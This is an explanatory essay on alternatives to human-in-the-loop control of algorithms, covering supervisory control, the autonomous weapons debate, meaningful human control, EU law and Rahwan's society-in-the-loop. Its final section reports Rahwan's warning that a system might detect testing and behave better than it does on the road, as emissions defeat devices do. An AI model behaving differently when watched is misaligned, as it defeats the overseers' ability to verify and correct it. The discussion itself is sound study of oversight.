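# Alternatives to Human-in-the-Loop Control of Algorithmic Decisions

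## What human-in-the-loop control is and what could replace it

Human-in-the-loop control requires a person to act or approve before an automated system's decision takes effect. Many laws and ethical codes call for it when algorithms help to decide who gets a loan, which benefit claims an agency investigates, or what an army fires at. The rationale is that the machine may be wrong and somebody should be there to notice. But people can also control an algorithm by setting the rule it applies, banning its use, or reviewing its record and changing the algorithm. Some scholars want to rely more on these other forms of control, exercised by the public or by institutions that act for it.

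### Origins in supervisory control

The phrase "human in the loop" comes from engineering, where a control loop is the cycle in which a machine, such as a thermostat, senses the state of something, acts on it, senses the result and adjusts. In the 1970s Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied what work remained for people once a computer ran the loop by itself. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) dealt with remotely operated machines for jobs at depths that strain human divers. An operator might store the commands for taking a nut off a bolt, set a robot arm to run them, and grab the controls if the arm slipped. Sheridan and Verplank also drew up a scale of ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything by hand (level 1) to a machine that does the whole task without help (level 10).

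Sheridan called the person's part in such a system supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defined it as one or more human operators setting the starting conditions for a computer, adjusting it from time to time and receiving information from it, while the computer itself closes the loop with the outside world through its sensors and effectors (the arms, motors and valves that act on things). The term is an analogy with an office supervisor, whose staff turn general directives into detailed actions and report back in summary. The supervisor of a machine repeats five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. Feedback is almost immediate when the operator monitors and makes small adjustments, slower when an intervention leads to new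 instructions, and slowest when learning informs planning.

In this original picture, nobody approves every action. The computer works under what Sheridan and Hennessy call "blanket authorization". They justified this by arguing that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in a complex system, and might be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with all the information. Present-day rules that put a person in the loop are therefore more demanding than the engineering idea behind them, because they require the supervisor to judge each case.

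### In, on and out of the loop

The familiar three-way division between human in, on and out of the loop owes much to the debate about weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, described human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force only with a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons do both under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and human-out-of-the-loop weapons do both without any human input or interaction. The same division works for any algorithm. If the person does nothing, a system with a human on the loop carries out its decision, while a system with a human in the loop does not.

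The boundaries between these categories are unclear, however. Human Rights Watch itself counted a weapon with a supervisor as out of the loop if the supervision was too limited to matter. The Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" also covers weapons both with and without a human supervisor, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out. The usual definition of such a system, which the Pentagon adopted in 2012, is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Williams (2015), in *Democracy and regulating autonomous weapons*, observed that missile and ship defences such as Patriot and Phalanx already seem to meet this definition. In 2011, Britain's Ministry of Defence had set a much stricter requirement, that the machine have a human level of awareness of its situation, so the same gun could count as autonomous under the American definition but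 only automatic under the British one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still complained that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop matters in practice because armed forces have reasons to move from the first to the second. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the US targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes current practice as human-in-the-loop, meaning that a human initiates actions, and foresees systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets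 by itself. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing current practice.

### What the person is there to do

Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, gives the human in the loop two functions. The first is to spot and correct misbehaviour. If a credit-scoring system refuses an adult because somebody mistyped an age, a person who looks at the applicant's photograph may notice the error. If an armed drone's vision system mistakes a civilian for a combatant, the operator, "it is hoped", will override it. The second function is to be accountable for harm. A person who will bear the consequences of a mistake has a motive to prevent it, and others have grounds for trust. Rahwan saw no substitute for this second function until people find a way to punish algorithms.

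Catching errors and bearing responsibility do not always go together. An operator who approves a hundred targets in an hour may catch no errors and still take the blame for them, while an auditor may find a serious fault for which no single person is to blame. American legislators have started to ask for the two separately. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would require both "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Working alongside a machine does not make a person feel responsible, either. Sheridan, in *Automation*, listed "diffusion and abandonment of responsibility" among the ways in which automation alienates the people who work with it.

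Rahwan also noted that the accountable person can be closely or only distantly involved in the act. That person may be a drone operator in a tight loop, or one of the programmers of a self-driving car, whose loop is a development cycle of several years. If that is right, neither function requires a human at the moment of decision, and it is reasonable to ask where else people could be involved.

### Four points of control

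People can exercise control at four points: the single decision, the rule or threshold that the algorithm applies, the choice to deploy it, and the review of what it has done. These correspond fairly closely to the steps in Sheridan and Hennessy's cycle. Their planning step includes deciding what the computer should handle automatically and when to shut it down, which is a small version of the choice to deploy. Instructing the computer sets the rule, monitoring and intervening deal with single decisions, and learning is the review. One operator may do all of this in a power station, but in a government or an army different people control each point, and much of the argument is about who they should be.

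A hypothetical welfare agency uses a system that scores every claim from 0 to 1 for likelihood of fraud after reading it, and flags those that score above a threshold. A second hypothetical system is a drone that searches an area, compares its sensor data with stored descriptions of enemy soldiers and vehicles, and attacks when it finds a match.

Under control of the single decision, a caseworker opens each flagged file before the agency stops a payment. She may see that the undeclared income was a brother repaying a loan, or that a clerk got one digit wrong. For the drone, an operator looks at the picture and confirms or refuses each target, so the weapon is no longer autonomous. Either arrangement can shift from in the loop to on the loop, so that the agency stops the payment unless the caseworker objects within five days, or the drone fires unless the operator aborts within ten seconds.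 The caseworker sees only the claims that the system flags, so she can help honest claimants but never sees the fraud it missed.

A caseworker cannot tell from a single file whether the rule itself is fair. Suppose the agency handles 100,000 claims a year, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. With the threshold at 0.9, the system flags 1,000 claims, half of them fraudulent. With the threshold at 0.7, it flags 5,000, of which 800 are fraudulent. The lower threshold catches 300 more frauds but puts 3,700 more honest people under investigation. Somebody has to decide whether that trade-off is fair for all the files together, and if no public body does, the software supplier probably will. For the drone, the rule sets how closely an object must match before the weapon attacks, where and for how long it may search, and how much harm to bystanders is tolerable. Rahwan includes the degree of collateral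 damage, "if any", that is acceptable in autonomous warfare among the questions on which a society has to agree.

The decision whether to deploy a system comes before any of this. A legislature can forbid the agency to score claims at all, or allow it only for certain benefits. States can ban the weapon by treaty, a defence ministry can decline to field it, and a commander can decline to launch it over a particular town. American policy already relies heavily on control at this stage. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires realistic testing of systems. Some autonomous weapons also need a review by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, as the department explained when it updated the directive.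 The word "appropriate" is deliberately loose. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a government white paper that calls it "a flexible term", which leaves room for weapons that don't need an operator to approve each target.

The quality of a check at this point depends on how much time people give it. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) warned the Secretary of Defense that a hurried revision could compress testing or curtail commanders' judgement. Weaker testing would matter more for a weapon without a human in the loop, because testing has to replace part of what an operator would do.

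The two examples differ in how much a later review can repair. A benefits claimant can appeal, an auditor can check whether the flags fall mostly on one group of people, and the agency can pay back the money and raise the threshold. Late repayment is a remedy, though it may be little comfort to someone who has lost a flat in the meantime. Armies also hold inquiries, whatever weapon was used. Bloomberg reports that in 2026 the Pentagon announced one into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. An inquiry can lead to punishment, compensation or the withdrawal of a weapon, which may prevent later deaths but cannot reverse those that have already happened.

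### The alternatives and what divides them

Defenders of meaningful human control want to keep people at the single decision, with enough understanding, time and power to direct the system and answer for what it does. The other positions move the weight of control to the rule, the deployment and the review:

- Rahwan's society-in-the-loop would have society as a whole negotiate the values that an algorithm serves and monitor whether it complies.
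- Researchers who work on aggregation rules would gather many people's judgements about particular cases and turn them into one choice by a procedure such as voting.
- Advocates of deliberation would ask mini-publics, groups of citizens chosen by lot, to learn about a question, discuss it and recommend the rules.
- Supporters of institutional oversight would have public bodies approve a system before anyone uses it, and audit or stop it as a whole.
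- Some writers would take control of this kind to war; Williams, for one, argues that weapons will act too fast for rules aimed at the moment of attack, and calls for democracies to debate what part such weapons should play in military violence at all.

An agency could adopt several of these alternatives and still keep its caseworkers. All of them act more slowly than case-by-case review. Rahwan compares his proposal to public feedback on laws and regulations, as opposed to feedback on frequent small decisions. In Sheridan and Hennessy's terms, the proposal belongs to the outer loop, where learning feeds back into planning. A correction in the outer loop applies to every later case, but it comes too late for the people whose cases revealed the problem.

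The positions differ on three questions. The first is whether human reviewers catch errors. If caseworkers approve most flags without scrutiny, reviewing individual decisions does little more than provide someone to blame, and the case for moving control elsewhere is much stronger. If they catch most of the mistakes, removing their review would lead to more wrongly stopped payments.

Another question is whether public input gives a rule authority. An agency could ask a million people where to set the fraud threshold and follow their answer exactly. It isn't obvious that a claimant under investigation would have more reason to accept the result, particularly if few of the million had ever needed benefits.

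It is unclear whether either kind of control, a reviewer for each decision or public say over the rules, is enough when the decision is whether to kill. The law of armed conflict protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and a man who was a lawful target when the drone took off may have dropped his rifle by the time it arrives. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, doubts that autonomous weapons can recognise such signals as a human does. A rule written months earlier, however democratically, can require the weapon to spare him, but the weapon still has to recognise that he is surrendering. According to Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026), the United Nations talks of November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, after Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the 128 countries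 involved will keep talking until 2028.

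## The case for human control of each decision

Defenders of human control over individual decisions think the person who signs off on a decision should know enough about the case to judge it, have time to do so, be able to refuse, and answer for the result. They call this standard "meaningful human control." The term comes from the debate about weapons, and philosophers have since extended it to self-driving cars and other civilian systems.

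### Control over individual attacks

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British campaign group Article 36. The British government had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. Yet a 2011 doctrine note from its Ministry of Defence described a drone that looks for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the requirements of international humanitarian law. Article 36 objected that somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so a promise of human control means little until the government specifies how much control it requires.

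The group asked for control over each individual attack. Operators and planners would need information about the target area, why the system proposed a particular object, the aims of the mission and the likely effects. A person would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several objects, but Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful when a system carries out several attacks that each need fresh thought.

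The words "over individual attacks" tie control to each decision, but many people who took up the phrase left them out. In 2014 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that the shortened phrase could refer to weapon systems, to their critical functions or to individual attacks. A ministry that tests a weapon and trains its crews has some control over the system but may have none over a particular attack.

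Under the original demand, the caseworker at the hypothetical welfare agency would need to know why the system flagged a claim and what losing the payment would mean for the claimant. The payment would continue until she acted, and she would be accountable if she stopped it.

### How much control is enough

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), Noel Sharkey, then chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, ranks forms of control by whether they let the person deliberate. He starts from a distinction in psychology between fast, automatic reasoning and slow deliberation. People reasoning automatically settle on one explanation and overlook missing evidence. An operator may mistake a man firing a rifle for a fighter, when a quick look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats. Deliberation can correct such mistakes, but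 stress and time pressure easily disrupt it.

The table shows Sharkey's five levels, with an equivalent for the welfare agency added to each.

| Level | Control of a weapon | Equivalent in the welfare agency | Sharkey's verdict on the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | A caseworker reads the claims and decides which to investigate | Ideal |
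| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | The system lists suspicious claims and she chooses which to pursue | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | The system selects a claim and the agency stops the payment once she approves | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | The agency stops the payment unless she objects within five days | Unacceptable |
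| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | The agency stops the payment and nobody looks | Unacceptable |

Level 3 is what most people mean by a human in the loop, but Sharkey rejects it because operators tend to trust what the computer proposes. He also rejects level 4 because the attack goes ahead if the person does nothing, which reverses the legal presumption in favour of civilians. The caseworker who opens every flagged file is nominally at level 3. She can deliberate much as Sharkey wants if she has an hour for each file and can phone the claimant, but not if she has only ninety seconds.

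Sharkey also wants commanders to be fully aware of the target area, able to respond to changes since the attack was planned, and able to call it off quickly. His committee had made similar demands in 2014. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, replied that such demands describe control that has rarely existed in war. A slung stone cannot be called back, and armies have attacked places they could not fully see since at least the invention of the catapult. If soldiers have almost never had meaningful control, the concept cannot explain what autonomous weapons would change.

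Horowitz and Scharre's own example of missing control is a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and so fires a weapon. This person acts without knowing anything about the target or the consequences. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends entirely on sensors and computers for information. But the pilot combines what they show with knowledge of the weapon and the situation, and judges whether the shot is lawful. From comparisons like this, Horowitz and Scharre derived three components of meaningful human control:

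- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively.

This standard requires less human approval than Sharkey's. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can shoot down incoming missiles and rockets without a person approving each interception. They judged that these systems are also under meaningful human control, because people set the rules of engagement, switch the systems on, supervise them and can switch them off. On Sharkey's scale, the same systems would be at level 4.

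### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical account of meaningful human control goes further in separating control from human presence. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, a man with agoraphobia may see that he ought to go out and help somebody in the street but be unable to leave the house. His behaviour does not respond to a reason he accepts, so he lacks the control that would make him blameworthy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the people and the machine together as the process, and derive from the theory two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

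The first condition is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They borrow the term from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose a commander uses a system to find out whether there are children at a target. Tracking requires that:

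- if children were present, the system would report them;
- if no children were present, the system would not report any.

The system's behaviour must match people's reasons with reasonable reliability across the range of situations it may meet. It must also change when those reasons change, so that if children are discovered, the plan changes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It gave good answers, but it relied on snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, and so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

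The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like the drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody satisfies the condition.

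For the welfare agency, the relevant reasons are to stop payments to people who cheat and to leave honest claimants alone. One claimant's undeclared income was her brother repaying a loan. If the system would flag her wherever the money came from, it is tracking unexplained deposits, just as the classifier tracked snow. A caseworker who asks about the deposit can correct this, because she is part of the process that leads to the decision. A question about loans on the claim form might also correct it. Alternatively, the agency could use the system only for simple faults such as duplicate claims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest the same kind of solution for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists, which is to put the two in separate lanes.

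Tracing depends on who understands the system's errors. With the threshold at 0.7, the example system flags 5,000 claims, of which 4,200 are honest. The head of the fraud unit satisfies the condition if she knows this figure, knows what a stopped payment does to a household, and accepts that people will blame her for the mistakes, even if no caseworker opens a file. A caseworker in the loop who approves flags without any idea of the error rate does not satisfy it.

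Neither condition, then, strictly requires a human in the loop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. They argue that a person can be in control without being close to the outcome in time or space, and that being in the loop is not enough for control. They also allow the tracked reasons to be those of legislators or policy-makers instead of the operator's. But they warn that control does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control, and is guilty because of it. A minister who lowers the fraud threshold to save money, knowing that honest people will suffer, would be in a similar position.

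Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account still gives practical support to defenders of human review. They judged that the robots of 2018 could not follow the reasoning that the law of war requires, and that a weapon attacking without supervision in an unpredictable environment would not be under meaningful human control. When a machine cannot track the relevant reasons, a person who can must be closely involved in the decision. How often this is necessary depends on the machine and may change as machines improve.

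### Why a person should look at each case

The oldest argument for human control of each decision is that rules cannot foresee every case. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that equity corrects the law where the law fails because it is general. If the agency added an exception for repaid family loans, it would still not cover a claimant who had sold a bicycle, or one whose former husband had paid six months of child support at once. The advocacy group Article 36 thought that some rules cannot work at all without judgement. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, but it contains no formula for when harm becomes excessive.

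Better machines weaken this argument less than one might expect because, as Amoroso and Tamburrini point out in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, machines and people make different kinds of mistakes. Researchers have used deliberately misleading inputs to make image-recognition systems mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A system that is more accurate than soldiers on average could therefore make a disastrous error that any soldier would have noticed. But a reviewer who sees things differently from the machine will sometimes overrule it when it is right, so her review is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes.

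A second argument is that people are owed consideration as individuals. With the threshold at 0.9, half of the claimants the agency flags are honest. The flag shows how often people with similar records cheat, but not which of the flagged claimants are honest. A claimant can reasonably want somebody to look at what she herself did before the agency takes away her income. Writers on war make a related argument from human dignity. Unlike the argument from unforeseen cases, this one would hold even if the machine were proven to make fewer mistakes than caseworkers. However, it requires real attention to the claimant, and she may get more of that from one proper appeal hearing than from a hurried reviewer.

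A reviewer can also stop a harm before it occurs, while an appeal or an audit can only respond to it. Amoroso and Tamburrini call a person in this position a "fail-safe actor". Because people work slowly, they also limit how far an error spreads. If a software update made the agency's system read weekly earnings as daily earnings, the agency could stop thousands of payments overnight without reviewers, whereas a caseworker would probably notice the problem within the first dozen absurd files. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that human control in war ties the pace of attacks to human reaction times and guards against runaway exchanges between autonomous weapons. However, review delays correct decisions too, and a missile defence that waited for approval of every shot could fail to stop an attack.

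### What European law requires

European law adopts a version of this position for civilian decisions. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone credit or ending their benefits would normally qualify.

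Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. For contract and consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision, but these rights can be exercised after the decision is made. The article therefore comes close to requiring a human in the loop by default, but can require only human review on request where an exception applies. A parliament could authorise the welfare agency to stop payments automatically if the law included suitable safeguards.

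Much depends on the word "solely", since an organisation might try to escape the article by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes. European data protection authorities rejected this in joint guidelines of 2018, which call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. Courts have taken a similar line:

- In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice dealt with a German credit agency whose poor scores led banks to refuse loans in almost all cases. It held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could say that it only calculated, and the bank that a human decided.
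- In a case about Uber drivers who had lost their accounts over suspected fraud, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in 2023 that the company had not shown that its staff's part in the decisions was much more than symbolic.
- In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which began when a woman was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check, the Court of Justice held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data. A bare mathematical formula is not enough.

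By the reasoning in these cases, Article 22 would probably still apply to the agency if a caseworker followed the fraud score almost every time.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

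Most of this is compatible with a human on the loop. Article 14 requires prior approval only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control. The fraud-scoring system would very likely count as high-risk, because the Act's list of sensitive uses includes decisions to grant, reduce or reclaim essential public benefits. The drone would fall outside the Act, which excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

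Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force that July postponed it, as the *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

### Is "meaningful" too vague?

Critics of the standard doubt that anyone can apply it. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition it would be a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that merely shifts the argument to what counts as meaningful. In *Taming Killer Robots*, published by the US Air Force's university, Cook calls the standard "useless, and potentially harmful" unless it is refined, but recommends adopting it with a three-factor test to make it specific. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control,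 Anyway?* finds no consensus on the threshold for meaningful control and recommends tracing where human judgement enters over a weapon's life cycle.

The vagueness was partly deliberate. Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 explain in their 2016 briefing, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, that "meaningful" mainly signals that states need to define the concept together. As a starting point, they say control improves when the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, when users have accurate information about the aim, the technology and the context, when people can act and intervene in time, and when somebody is accountable. They expect the decision about where to draw the final line to be political.

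Amoroso and Tamburrini agree that "constructive ambiguity" helped to bring states with different positions into the discussion, but they try to remove that ambiguity. In their view, human control of a weapon is meaningful if it prevents malfunctions from harming civilians, keeps somebody criminally responsible, and leaves decisions about life and death to moral agents. They doubt that one formula can achieve this for every weapon. They consider the Dutch government's proposal to locate control in the planning of an attack too permissive for weapons that search for targets among civilians, and a ban on all autonomy too strict, because it would outlaw defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets.

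They would require control at level 1 or 2 of a slightly modified version of Sharkey's scale for every weapon unless states agreed otherwise. Exceptions would be if-then rules about what the weapon does, where it operates and how it works. If a weapon only defends against objects such as missiles and operates in a sufficiently predictable setting, a supervisor with a veto (level 4) may be enough. Approval of each target (level 3) could be enough when people have chosen the targets in advance, or where no civilians are present, as on the high seas. Long searches, machine learning and swarming would be reasons for stricter control. They would rule out level 5 unless the limits on time and place were so tight that a human had in effect chosen the target.

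A welfare agency could write the same kind of rules. The system could raise a payment on its own, but a caseworker would have to investigate before the agency stopped a family's only income. "Meaningful" would then have a specific definition for each type of decision, and an auditor could check whether the agency complied.

Later work has tried to make tracking and tracing usable for designers. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, aimed to resolve an ambiguity in the concept so that designers could apply it more easily. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful human control*, proposed four properties for engineers to build in. One is that the system must stay within explicitly stated, morally acceptable conditions of use. Another is that people should bear no more responsibility than their ability and authority to control the system justify. By that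 test, the agency could not blame a caseworker for errors if it gave her ninety seconds per file.

These replies answer the charge that the standard has no content, but they don't produce agreement on where to draw the line. Civilian law can manage without such agreement because courts settle disputed cases, as the Amsterdam court did when it assessed the role of Uber's staff. Amoroso and Tamburrini can't rely on a comparable court for weapons, and they acknowledge that the United States and other major military powers have resisted a binding treaty. Under their scheme, governments would have to negotiate in advance which attacks need a person's approval.

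## The case for a social contract over algorithms

A caseworker at the welfare agency cannot legitimately decide how many honest people it should investigate to catch one more fraud, because claimants and taxpayers have different interests and neither group chose her to decide between them. Rahwan based his case for society-in-the-loop on trade-offs like this, first in a blog post in August 2016 and a year later in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*.

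### Why an operator is not enough

Rahwan starts with a pilot supervising an autopilot, a case where a human in the loop works well. Everybody on board shares the goal of landing safely, so the pilot only has to be competent.

Other algorithms affect people whose interests conflict. Rahwan's examples include software that controls millions of self-driving cars, filters that choose the news for millions of citizens, and programs that allocate labour and resources across an economy. If a car's software puts passengers first, it may increase the risk to pedestrians, who didn't buy the car and had no say in its design. Economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality. An expert may be able to measure the harm, but can't determine from expertise alone who ought to bear it.

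Societies already make such choices through politics. A speed limit of zero would prevent every road accident, but regulators look for a balance the public will accept and adjust it as they learn. Rahwan thinks software makes the same choice harder to see, because the trade-off may result from many subtle design decisions. A system that keeps learning may also drift towards a trade-off its programmers never intended.

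Rahwan concludes that oversight of these systems should resemble the relation between a government and its citizens more than that between a drone and its operator. An operator's job gives her no right to decide whose safety or income matters more, though her employer may have that right. The gap in authority may be smaller for public bodies than he suggests, since a welfare agency acts under a law that an elected parliament passed. It is widest for private companies, whose algorithms he also counts as "effective sovereigns" over parts of people's lives.

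### The formula and the two agreements

Rahwan sums up his proposal as "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", where SITL stands for society-in-the-loop and HITL for human-in-the-loop. The social contract has to settle how to trade values against each other, such as security against privacy, or one notion of fairness against another. It also has to settle who gains and who loses, for example how passengers and pedestrians should share the extra safety that driverless cars make possible.

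The welfare agency example shows how notions of fairness can conflict. Suppose self-employed people make half of the agency's 100,000 claims and commit 800 of the 1,000 frauds, while employees make the other half and commit 200. With the threshold at 0.7, the system catches 80% of the frauds in each group, and 16% of its flags are correct in each. But it flags 4,000 claims from the self-employed and 1,000 from employees, so an honest self-employed claimant has a 6.8% chance of being investigated and an honest employee a 1.7% chance. To equalise those chances, the agency would have to accept less reliable flags for one group or catch a smaller share of that group's frauds.

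### Three kinds of consent

Social contract theorists justify a government by the agreement of the people it rules. Rahwan borrows Thomas Hobbes's idea that people accept a sovereign because somebody has to enforce contracts between strangers, and Jean-Jacques Rousseau's idea that the sovereign should carry out the general will. He wants to embed that will in algorithms. But agreement can be explicit, tacit or hypothetical, and Rahwan does not say which kind his contract needs.

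Actual consent is the most convincing basis for a social contract, and the rarest. Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), called it the best foundation of government but observed that nearly all governments had begun in conquest or usurpation. People often give little real consent to algorithms either. *Terms-we-Serve-with* (Rakova, Ma and Shelby, 2022) argues that people's contracts with technology companies have failed to give them meaningful consent or a way to contest what happens to them, and proposes a different kind of contract to shift the balance of power. A benefits claimant who must tick a box to have her claim considered has no real choice.

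John Locke thought that people could also consent tacitly, for instance by walking on a government's roads. According to class notes from Pomona College, he held that people could revoke tacit consent but not express consent. Hume replied that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on daily wages is not free to leave his country. He compared Locke's argument to claiming that a man consents to a captain's rule by staying on a ship, though others carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he left.

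Hypothetical agreement is what people would accept under suitable conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* describes a general model in which imagined parties choose rules in a specified setting, and real people have reason to follow those rules if they can share the imagined parties' reasons. David Gauthier's parties bargain for their own advantage without relying on moral judgements. John Rawls's parties choose behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own place in society. Nobody there would know whether a fraud threshold would save them taxes or cost them a month's rent.

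The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin questioned how an agreement that nobody made could bind anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that modern theories appeal to people's reason rather than the binding power of a promise. It also discusses a different problem, raised by the philosopher Gerald Gaus. If the imagined parties are as diverse as real people, they may agree that several contracts are better than none but disagree about which is best. Claimants and taxpayers might all want some check for fraud, but disagree about whether a threshold of 0.7 or 0.9 is better. Reasoning about hypothetical agreement could then rule out the worst rules, but the agency would need another procedure to choose among the rest.

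### Articulating, negotiating and verifying

Rahwan names three tasks needed to put the idea into practice. The first is to state values in a form engineers can build into a system. Lawyers and ethicists are good at spotting moral hazards, he writes, but do not always express what they want in terms a designer can use. For example, a programmer cannot work out where to put the threshold from "Treat claimants with respect." He suggests design methods that start from values, public surveys about moral dilemmas, and automated analysis of how people on social media react when AI systems do wrong. He accepts much of the journalist Walter Lippmann's doubt about public opinion, but thinks experts alone cannot dictate a society's values.

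Negotiating trade-offs first requires measuring the externalities, which is difficult when harm passes through a long chain of causes. Rahwan thinks a settlement could then be reached either by aggregating people's preferences, for instance with a voting rule, or by computing what rational people would accept, as Derek Leben proposed for self-driving cars. The two methods could give different answers, because a vote records people's actual preferences while Leben's method relies on hypothetical agreement.

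The last task is to verify that the system complies. Rahwan doesn't think that publishing source code would achieve much, because discrimination often arises only when an algorithm is run on particular data. He would judge algorithms by their behaviour, as people judge each other. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney took this approach when she showed that web searches for names common among African Americans brought up advertisements suggesting an arrest record. Professional auditors could test algorithms this way routinely by sending made-up job applications to a program that matches candidates with employers. An auditor of the welfare agency could submit pairs of claims that differ only in the surname.

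Software could also do some of the oversight. Amitai and Oren Etzioni proposed "oversight programs" that monitor and audit other AI systems while they operate. Rahwan imagines one that measures the bias of a news filter in real time and raises an alarm when the bias passes a limit. Somebody would still have to define bias and choose the limit, so the oversight program would need its own public mandate.

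Rahwan also warns that a system may behave differently during testing. He compares this to the "defeat devices" that let cars pass emissions tests and then pollute on the road. A self-driving car's software might detect a simulation from the improbable number of ethical dilemmas in it, and drive more considerately than usual. He therefore wants continuous monitoring under real conditions as well as tests before certification. For the welfare agency, this would mean studying payments it has actually stopped, so some claimants would lose money before an auditor noticed a pattern.

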